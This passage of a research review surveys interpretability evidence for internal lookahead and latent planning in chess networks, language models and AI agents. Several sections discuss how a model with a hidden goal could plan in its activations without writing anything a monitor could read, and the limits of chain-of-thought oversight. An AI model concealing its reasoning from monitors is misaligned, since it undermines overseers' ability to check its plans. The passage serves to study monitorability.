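Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares lines, using puzzles where it had no clear preference between two first moves, each leading to a different third move. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

This is good evidence that the network can look ahead along two lines in the same forward pass, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score makes the others more likely. If the score of each first move reflects where its line leads, choosing the highest score would be a simple form of search. Cruz's experiments do not show how the network arrives at those scores, and Cruz acknowledges that they cannot distinguish true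 planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computations of the newer Leela network into thousands of simpler features and matched many of them to chess ideas, such as a rook defending a row. For each of the network's top two moves in a position, they collected the 100 most influential features. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features, and less than 2% when the network was confident in its choice. Removing a feature also affected other features in the same set much more than those in the other set.

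The network therefore appears to evaluate candidate moves in parallel and largely separately. Some of this separation follows from its design, because it scores each move from the squares where that move starts and ends. The overlap rose to 14% when both moves started from the same square. Together with Cruz's results, this makes search plausible, but nobody has found a procedure in Leela that extends, scores and discards lines. Researchers have largely found such a procedure in the Sokoban network.

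### Solutions that appear and then vanish

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined the network's failures. They used a method called the logit lens, which skips the later layers and passes each layer's activations directly to the part of the network that scores moves. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

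Stopping the network at an earlier layer makes it play much worse. In a tournament between versions stopped at different layers, the rating rose from 351 for the bare input to 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the complete network. But in some puzzles, the winning move was the top move at an earlier layer and not in the complete network. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

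About 87% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters of the correct first moves give check. In 68% of cases, the network instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those take the solver at most two moves.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions to test whether lookahead had failed. They found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects, so the network was still looking ahead along the winning line. The square of the third move was again unusually important, and removing the same single number from L12H12 again cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move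 was still the network's first choice after the last round of attention, and only the final step of the last layer replaced it.

The network's training target does not explain the forgotten puzzles. Leela learns to predict how often a tree search will try each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

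### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour moves that are safe in the chess player's sense, such as those that protect the king. To measure this, they used formulas from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of each king. For a feature c, they calculated

Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

where π(m) is the probability that a layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much that move changes the feature's score. If a layer gives a 25% chance to a move that adds 80 points of threats against the opponent and 75% to one that adds none, its Δc for threats is 20. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers put more weight on the player's own safety.

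They then steered the network away from this preference by pushing its activations at layer 13 in the direction that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. The push was half the typical size of the activations at that layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Pushes in random directions did not produce this improvement.

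This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but 71.7% may overstate how much. With the same intervention, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the intervention did more than restore solutions the network had already found. Puzzles usually reward aggressive moves, so a network that plays more aggressively will solve some of them for that reason alone.

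Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and favored a capture instead. They traced this to a feature that detected a white pawn near White's own king. Removing the feature raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. This is a single position, but they found the failure with a different method.

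The last layer still helps overall, adding about 600 rating points. Preferring safe moves presumably helps in most games but hurts in the unusual positions that make good puzzles.

### Ordinary games and imitation of search

All of these experiments use puzzles, so they provide little evidence about how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the newer network directly on puzzle solutions. Its success rate on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 rating points, and it scored only about a fifth of the points against the original. Skill at finding combinations is evidently only part of what makes the network strong, and lookahead could be important in puzzles while contributing much less elsewhere.

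Leela's training also limits the comparison with other networks. The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone, whereas Leela learned by imitating the results of a search. Something like search would clearly help a network predict those results in a single pass. The training data contained only how often the search tried each immediate move, not the sequences of moves it examined, so Leela still had to learn how to represent later moves. But its lookahead does not show that a chess network trained without search results to imitate would develop the same ability.

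External search remains useful despite internal lookahead. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which describes a chess network trained explicitly to look ahead, notes that even a one-move search using a network that evaluates positions still beats networks that choose a move directly.

Sandmann and colleagues see a parallel between Leela and language models trained to reason in writing. Such a model tries many lines of reasoning, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the network learns from the results of a kind of search. If the parallel holds, Leela may be a better guide to these models than its narrow task suggests, but the chess experiments cannot test this.

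### Safety claims that rest on finding a planner

Leela can look ahead and still miss a checkmate in two, as it does in about 2,000 of the forgotten puzzles. The planning mechanism is only one of several influences on its output, and a habit learned from ordinary games can outweigh it.

Evidence that a mechanism affects the output does not show that the network follows its plan. In one forgotten checkmate, removing the single number from L12H12 lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Lookahead was making that move almost six times as likely, but the network still gave another move a higher probability. It is reasonable to say that the network used its plan in this position, but it did not follow it.

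A network that plays bad moves may also still be able to plan. Miłosz and colleagues found that when the newer network chose the wrong move in a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. After 2,000 further training steps of self-play without search, it corrected 1,595 of 6,840 such errors. It corrected none of the 390 in which it had originally given the right move less than a 5% chance. Modest training can therefore bring out solutions that a network already ranks highly, and a safety test based only on behaviour could underestimate what a model will do after a small change.

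For the same reason, developers should not rely on a model's cautious habit to hold back a dangerous plan. In Leela, shifting the activations in one direction at one layer undid much of the caution. Even without this change, the complete engine finds most of the forgotten solutions when given enough tree search. Similarly, a language model inside a program that runs it many times and compares the results might act on a plan that it would have dropped in a single pass.

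None of these experiments suggests that Leela is dangerous, and the researchers did not look for a goal beyond winning. In a post announcing their findings, Jenner and colleagues called them "only mildly useful for AI safety". The methods could be more useful on a system whose plans matter, if researchers check which action the system finally takes and include situations where its plans conflict with its habits.

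## Evidence of planned words inside language models

Language models output one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) per forward pass, but they could still plan ahead, as chess and Sokoban networks do while outputting one move at a time. When a model processes a token, it stores some of the results, and its attention heads can read them at every later token. A model could therefore select a word early, store it and write towards it. It could also work out the same plan again at every token, as the feedforward Sokoban network does at every move.

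A model's activations can carry information about later words without the model planning for them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", which will help it two words later, but it would write "is" whatever the capital's name. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, "an" is right only because of the word after it. A model that writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant" is choosing the earlier word to fit the later one.

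### Early signs of later words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the activations at a single token of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to predict what the model would write after the next token. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's later output more than 48% of the time. This could happen without planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting needs no plan.

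*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for such results. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one token because it will be useful later, even if it does not help to predict the next token. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what it needs to predict the next token, which also happens to be useful later.

Training can produce pre-caching even though it scores a model only on predicting the next token. Let ℓ_j be the error at position j, and let θ_i be the weights as the model uses them at position i. (The weights are the same at every position, but it helps to count their effects separately.) Training adjusts the weights according to the sum

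Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j = i train the model to improve its current prediction, and the terms with j > i train it to do computation at position i that reduces a later error. Wu and colleagues trained a model without the j > i terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much worse it performed.

The first experiment used an artificial task. A small network read a series of random numbers and usually had to repeat the current one, x. With probability p, it instead had to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Ten sines are hard to compute at once, so it helps to compute each one as its number arrives. The network learned to do this even when p was 0.01 and each sine therefore had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for a network that always answers zero.

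On ordinary text, by contrast, myopic training raised the error of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from 3.28 to 3.40, so it gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. A version that could see only the current token had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the lookahead at this size. In the Pythia models, pre-caching became more important as size increased from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

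*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation, in which features that help predict the next token happen to help with later ones, over pre-caching, in which the model computes features specifically for later tokens. In Google's Gemma 2, the features most associated with pre-caching contributed less to predictions of the next few tokens than features that help predict the immediate next token.

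These results are averages over ordinary text, and a model might still plan in the few places where planning helps. Ma and Rui found that probes on ordinary text predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In rhyming couplets, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme far better, even though it came about eight tokens later on average.

Measuring pre-caching can also miss planning in which a model chooses "an" because it expects to write "accountant" after it. Representing "accountant" helps the model choose the very next word, "an", so even myopic training would reward it.

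### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

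To follow the computation, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute breaks the network's activations into 30 million features, many of which represent a recognisable idea, such as a particular word or sound. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made the model more likely to end the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line with "habit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the feature for the rhyming sound produced "jaguar".

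Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed both candidate words and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break, so the model seems to have selected the word at that point.

The planned word also affected the words before it. While the model was choosing "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which usually precede phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" made the model replace this part of the line with words that lead to "habit".

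The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Some results were clumsier, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude.

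Changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it, which is strong evidence that a language model can choose words for the sake of a later one, but weaker evidence about how often models do so. The 70% figure measures how well Haiku writes towards a word researchers inserted, not how often it picks one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tool missed some or the model does not always plan. They also report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes.

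The model represents both "rabbit" and "habit", which suggests that it keeps more than one ending available. Search would also require it to predict how each line would turn out and compare the results, and nobody has shown that it does this.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported a similar sign of planning in Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger model. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's activations into ordinary sentences, and the sentences described a plan to end a couplet with "rabbit". Like a probe, the tool does not show whether the model uses this information.

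### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen call planning that a model does not write out "latent planning", and they set two conditions for it. The model must have an internal representation of a word or idea that does both of the following:

- **Forward planning:** It causes the model to produce that word or idea later than the next token.
- **Backward planning:** It causes the model to write a context in which that word or idea fits.

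The experiments used five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The "accountant" test had 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Every model usually wrote "a" where that was correct. The two smallest models wrote "a" every time, the middle two got some of the "an" cases right, and the largest got more than 80% of them right.

Another test used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters usually wrote "are", while the larger ones made no mistakes. The small models could do the subtraction, since they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", but they did not use the result to choose the verb before it.

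Hanna and Ameisen then traced the features involved, using a method similar to that of Lindsey and colleagues. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" activated another feature that made the model write "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The changes made almost no difference where "a" was correct, probably because models write "a" by default.

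A simpler explanation is that "accountant" and "an" have similar representations, so activating one directly favours the other. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, which suggests that much of the influence passes through an intermediate step. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, but the researchers argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also planned.

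The middle-sized models often seem to fail because no plan forms. When they got "an" wrong, they had far fewer planning features active than when they got it right.

The results were weaker in Spanish, where a model must choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features to change. They had more success with Chinese measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. In a test of only ten sentences, they replaced the planned noun's features with those of a noun from another sentence, and the model switched to the other noun's measure word in up to 52% of cases.

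### Rhyming without planning the line

The "accountant" plans extend only one word past the article. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed with little planning. After the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed," for example, it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It began the second line without preparing for a particular ending. As the line neared its end, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to "stayed", which supplied the sound to match. When the researchers activated these features early, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

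At the end of the first line, the researchers also replaced the features for the original rhyme with those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features meet the condition for forward planning.

The test for backward planning compared second lines that the model had written with and without this change. The last word was removed from each line, and the model was then pushed towards the new rhyme in both cases. If the changed line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from that line, but it did so about equally often from either. The change did affect the words in the middle of the line, and in the two largest models it did so more than random variation would, but the new words didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach.

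This result differs from the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the tests also differ. Lindsey and colleagues inserted a particular word, whereas Hanna and Ameisen changed a sound that many words share. A line that must end in "rabbit" needs more preparation than one that can end in any word rhyming with "stayed".

In a minority of couplets, the Qwen models had features for a specific word shortly before they wrote it. Activating the feature for "night" while a model continued a children's story changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Larger models adapted their wording more often, but even in the largest, only about 10% of attempts produced the chosen word in a coherent sentence with suitable wording before it.

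### Separate abilities rather than one planner

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have piecemeal planning abilities rather than one general mechanism. In many of the successful cases, a feature for the later word activates features that shape the words before it, but the features it activates differ from task to task. A model learns to plan for a task if it has enough capacity and the task is common and important enough in training. It may therefore learn to choose between "a" and "an" without ever learning to plan a couplet.

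Comparing the models before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to respond to requests, supports this view. The training made the models slightly worse at choosing "a" or "an" and much better at choosing "is" or "are". The researchers attribute this to the training data, which included a lot of mathematics. The result is more like the collection of heuristics that sceptics of learned search expect than like the Sokoban network, which uses a few general rules everywhere on the board.

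They also suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn and the usual training method does little to encourage it. When a model fails to predict "an", training supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself does not supply these corrections, so it might encourage planning.

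### Rhymes that probes can read but most models do not use

Ma and Rui tested larger models than Hanna and Ameisen did, with up to 32 billion parameters in the Qwen3 family, 27 billion in Gemma-3 and 70 billion in Llama-3. Their probes found more information about the coming rhyme at the line break as models grew. They then patched activations between first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and counted how often the second line took the other rhyme. The table gives the results when they replaced the activations at every layer, for the largest model in each family and the next-largest Gemma-3 model:

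| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Most of the models take the rhyme information directly from the rhyming word when they produce the rhyme, but Gemma-3-27B first moves it to the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, the activations at the rhyming word determine the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62, and the activations at the line break determine it after that.

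Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Copying only the information from these heads changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts, and replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer changed it in 63%. Copying from random sets of heads had no effect. These figures come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 attempts each, and the 95% confidence interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

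*What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar experiments but describes the results differently. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model tested, and steering at the line break also worked in some, including Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The paper concludes that even the smallest models plan, though more weakly. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a plan, since a model that looks back at "fright" to find a rhyme may only be using the text already written.

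A model that stores the rhyme sound at the line break is not clearly planning. Ma and Rui measured whether the ending changed but did not test whether the earlier words led up to it. Their result for Gemma-3-27B is therefore evidence of forward planning but does not settle whether the model plans backward.

### Planning and improvising in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a stricter test. A feature counts as a plan only if it favours a particular later token and suppressing the feature in advance changes the next token, changes something in between, and removes the later token from the output. A feature that matters only just before its token appears counts as improvisation.

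Gemma-2-2B improvised its answer to the carrot couplet, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" became important only at the last word, when cues for the sound and for the idea of compulsion combined.

The same model did seem to plan in some programming problems. The researchers examined 60 problems it could solve and found 13 cases of planning and 11 of improvisation. The other 36 fitted neither label clearly. In one problem, the program had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. A feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote the first line of code, and the code it wrote sorted the digits. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different program that failed its tests.

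Another example is less convincing. The model wrote a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, which count balls stacked in a pyramid, and the researchers traced the "2" in it to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions. The model had apparently not yet read which numbers it had to find, so the feature can hardly be a plan for the formula, even though suppressing it changed the program.

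The researchers also tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had no instruction training. It solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for two competing continuations and followed the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the features for that continuation, the model produced the correct formula. They conclude that instruction training refines planning rather than creating it. But the sample is small and contains only problems that the instruction-trained version could solve, so the base version was always likely to do worse.

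### Horizon and branches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured planning without looking for particular features. They trained small language models on artificial tasks and compressed large blocks of activations into short codes. They then calculated how much the code A for the prompt reveals about the code B for a later step:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

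This quantity, called mutual information, is zero if the two codes are unrelated and grows as one becomes a better guide to the other.

When the models wrote sentences in an invented grammar, the prompt's activations contained the most information about the next token and only about a fifth as much about the token ten places after it. The researchers also gave the models a list of connections between numbered points and asked for a path from point 1 to point 2. In this task, the information about later steps stayed high. On paths with two intermediate points, the activations contained more information about the second than about the first, which the researchers compare to working backwards from the goal. The point next to the goal may also be easier to identify from the list.

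A test for awareness of alternatives used problems with two correct paths, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and a decoy path that shared no points with them. On short paths, the model's activations revealed 7.6 times as much about the correct path it did not take as about the decoy. On longer paths, where the model was right only 60% of the time, they revealed 1.45 times as much. Training models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

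These results show that the horizon depends on the task, but they are weak evidence that the model compares paths. The researchers did not change any activations to test whether the model used the information. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that a signal about an unchosen path could mean that the model worked out where the path leads, that it only stored how the points are connected, or that the tool reading the activations reconstructed the path itself.

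### Longer plans and goals beyond the text

The open models in these experiments are small compared with the most capable systems. The best evidence that a model plans a whole line comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outside researchers cannot examine as they can open models. Tracing features requires training a substitute network for each model, and few such networks exist for large open models. Planning increased with model size in the Qwen-3 family, but Llama-3.1-70B did not use the rhyme information that the much smaller Gemma-3-27B used, so size alone does not predict planning.

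The plans are also short, ranging from the next word or two to a line of verse. Hanna and Ameisen checked an earlier claim that models plan further ahead, and that a model asked to continue a story has already chosen which animal to introduce in the next sentence. Probes could often predict the animal, but when they copied the activations at the end of one prompt into another, the expected animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The sentences also did little to prepare for a particular animal, since many animals can be "small" and "curious".

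None of these experiments has found a plan that serves a goal beyond the text. The models planned to complete a rhyme, agree with a noun, solve a programming problem or find a path, all of which were part of the prompted task. Hanna and Ameisen study latent planning partly because a model with a secret goal could use it to plan without writing anything a monitor could read, but they found little complex planning of any kind in Qwen-3. A hidden goal might also not correspond to any single word that researchers could trace. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from an action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, and working back to the features that caused it, but researchers have done little of this so far.

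## How much AI agents plan in hidden activations and how much in writing

The plans that researchers have found inside language models extend over a few words or a line of verse. An AI agent that repairs software or researches a question has to plan over many actions, and current agents do much of this planning in text before they act. A person can read that text, and so can a monitor, a separate program that can stop the agent before it carries out a harmful plan. Plans in the activations are harder to read, because probes recover only what researchers train them to look for.

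### Why long chains of reasoning need text

Inside a standard transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that when a model computes something at layer 30, only the layers above can use it, even at later tokens. A model can store a planned rhyme and use it several words later, but it can't send the result back to the bottom layer for more processing unless it writes a token, which becomes part of the next input.

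In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit by a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of calculations it can do without passing through readable text. Each step is a simple operation on one or two numbers. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. They calculate that the depth is at most 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text raises the largest model's upper bound by only 20 steps.

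Complexity theorists widely believe that some planning problems require long chains of calculation, however much work a computer does in parallel. A model with limited depth should therefore struggle to do a lot of planning in one forward pass. But *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post about the design of an OpenAI model, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving as saying that specialists in the theory told him a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low. Researchers therefore have to test how much a model can work out before it writes anything.

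### What models can work out before writing

One kind of test asks a question that contains another question, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and answer without writing out either step. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models could not combine two of these facts without written reasoning, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

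Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, later tested models on real facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The newer models did much better than GPT-4:

| Model | Questions linking two facts | Questions linking three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On questions that linked four facts, every model did about as well as guessing. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent reasoning by starting the model's answer for it, and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

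The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 also depend on Greenblatt inserting the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. The numbers contain no information about the question and barely lengthen the longest chain of calculations, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, and the text doesn't show those computations.

A model can fail these questions because it recalls the facts poorly or because it can't link the steps. When Greenblatt supplied tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time.

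*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task that needs no outside knowledge. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the connections. The researchers count each point along the branch as one planning step.

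A tiny transformer trained only on this task managed three steps. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o managed five after extra training, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, managed seven after seeing examples in its prompt. Without examples, GPT-5.4 managed five, only one more than GPT-4o without examples or extra training. When trained to write out the path instead, models solved 20-step problems, the longest anyone tried, after 20 updates to their weights.

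A model counted as managing a given number of steps if it beat guessing by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of branches. That standard is generous, but the figures may also understate what models could do. Models trained only on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but some models trained on easier problems could then solve some of the eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. They cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead by practising on a mixture of easy and hard problems. The seven-step figure is therefore a measurement of one model on one task, and developers might raise it by changing the training.

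It is also hard to be sure that a model has not reasoned in writing, because it may work through a problem even when the prompt asks for only the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore compares 29 open models under two conditions. In one, the prompt asks for the answer alone. In the other, the researchers write the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens. The models that seem to benefit most from written reasoning differ between the two conditions. Even a strict limit allows more than one forward pass, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) acknowledges, because a model that writes 32 tokens runs 32 times. With that limit, models scored between 68% and 95% on MMLU and ARC, which consist largely of factual and science questions. Many such questions evidently need little written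 reasoning.

The most capable models may also write out less of their reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares the reasoning of several leading models and finds that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, settles on a correct approach earlier than others. The paper infers from the text that the model does the elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones, but the text can't show what the model computed in place of the missing steps.

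### Whether agents plan when they reason in writing

An agent that reasons in text has room to plan but may not use it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning usually amounts to choosing whatever looks best at the moment:

π(s) = argmax_a u(s, a)

Here s is the current situation, and u(s, a) scores an action a but may not count what follows from it. In the two-move game described earlier, an agent that scores only the immediate points takes the 1 on the left and misses the 10 on the right. The researchers prove that this loss has no upper limit, since the 10 could be replaced by any larger number.

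Keeping several partial plans does not solve the problem if the agent ranks them by the same scores. For example, if three first moves score 3, 2 and 0 and the agent keeps the best two, it discards the third even if that move would have led to 100 points. In some environments, though, simulating one more step is enough to find the best plan.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the argument by giving an agent questions it could answer by following links through a database of facts. For each question, they supplied part of the database containing a route to the answer. They used the same model (Llama 3.1 8B) and the same scores throughout, and changed only how the agent chose its next link. As routes got longer, accuracy fell quickly when the agent chose one link at a time or kept several partial routes, and more slowly when it simulated what would come next.

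Most of the loss in performance came from the first link the agent chose. The methods performed about equally well when the researchers forced the agent to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when the researchers forced it to start with a tempting wrong one. The researchers then built a planner called FLARE, which simulates possible futures, uses the results to choose one action, and plans again after taking it. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often outperformed GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning.

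These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The proofs apply to any agent whose scores ignore the future, but a model can plan in its written reasoning by accurately describing the consequences of several actions and comparing them. FLARE relies on a separate program for tree search, as Leela Chess Zero does, so its success is little evidence of what the model plans in its activations.

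Stronger models still have trouble looking far ahead. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 of them on points in long tasks where an agent had to choose between two directions. When the text so far contained the deciding fact, the models scored 62.3% on average. When the better direction would become clear only after more work, they scored 21.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

### What happens in an agent's activations during a long task

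Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, asked whether models use more of their layers as a task goes on. They collected complete records of agents doing research, writing code and working with tables. They then ran open models, including Qwen3, on these records and skipped one layer at a time. Suppose a later layer normally adds C to the activations but adds C′ when the researchers skip an earlier one. The effect of skipping the earlier layer is

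E = ‖C − C′‖ / ‖C‖

at whichever position in the text makes it largest. A value of 0.5 means that the later layer's contribution changed by half its normal size.

In the first turn of a coding task, skipping a layer affected only a few others. By the fourth turn, it affected most of the network. Layers 10 to 45, which had barely influenced later predictions at first, had become important. Cui and Luo found the same pattern in more samples from all three kinds of task, and when one model processed records that another had produced. In later turns, layers more often cancelled part of what earlier layers had added, which the researchers interpret as correction.

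An agent's input also grows with every turn, so the change could be due to the longer text rather than harder planning. The study suggests that long tasks use hidden capacity that short ones leave idle, but the number of layers is fixed, so the same limit on a single forward pass still applies.

An agent can also compute something useful and then fail to act on it. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan et al., 2026) studied three models in two simulated environments. In the first, an agent had 24 moves to cross a 5×5 grid while seeing only the four neighbouring squares. In the second, it searched a simulated shop for a product that matched an instruction. The agents often repeated actions without making progress. In the grid, Qwen2.5-7B repeated a pair of actions at some point in 81.2% of its attempts and reached the goal in only 12.6%.

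The researchers trained probes to read how good each available action was. For the grid, this meant the length of the shortest route to the goal after each move, given what the agent had seen so far. For the shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the agent continue 40 times and averaging the results. They then counted how often the probe identified the better action while the agent preferred a worse one:

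| Model | Grid | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 39.8% |

The opposite case, where the agent was right and the probe was wrong, happened in less than 2% of grid decisions and at most 12.7% of shop decisions.

A probe might work out the answer itself from a map of the grid that the activations also contain. This is less likely where the agent had to go around an obstacle, because the probe still ranked the moves correctly there, while a simple rule based on straight-line distance along the grid did not. But changing the activations along the direction the probe reads had little consistent effect on the agent's choices, so the agent may not use the information in that form.

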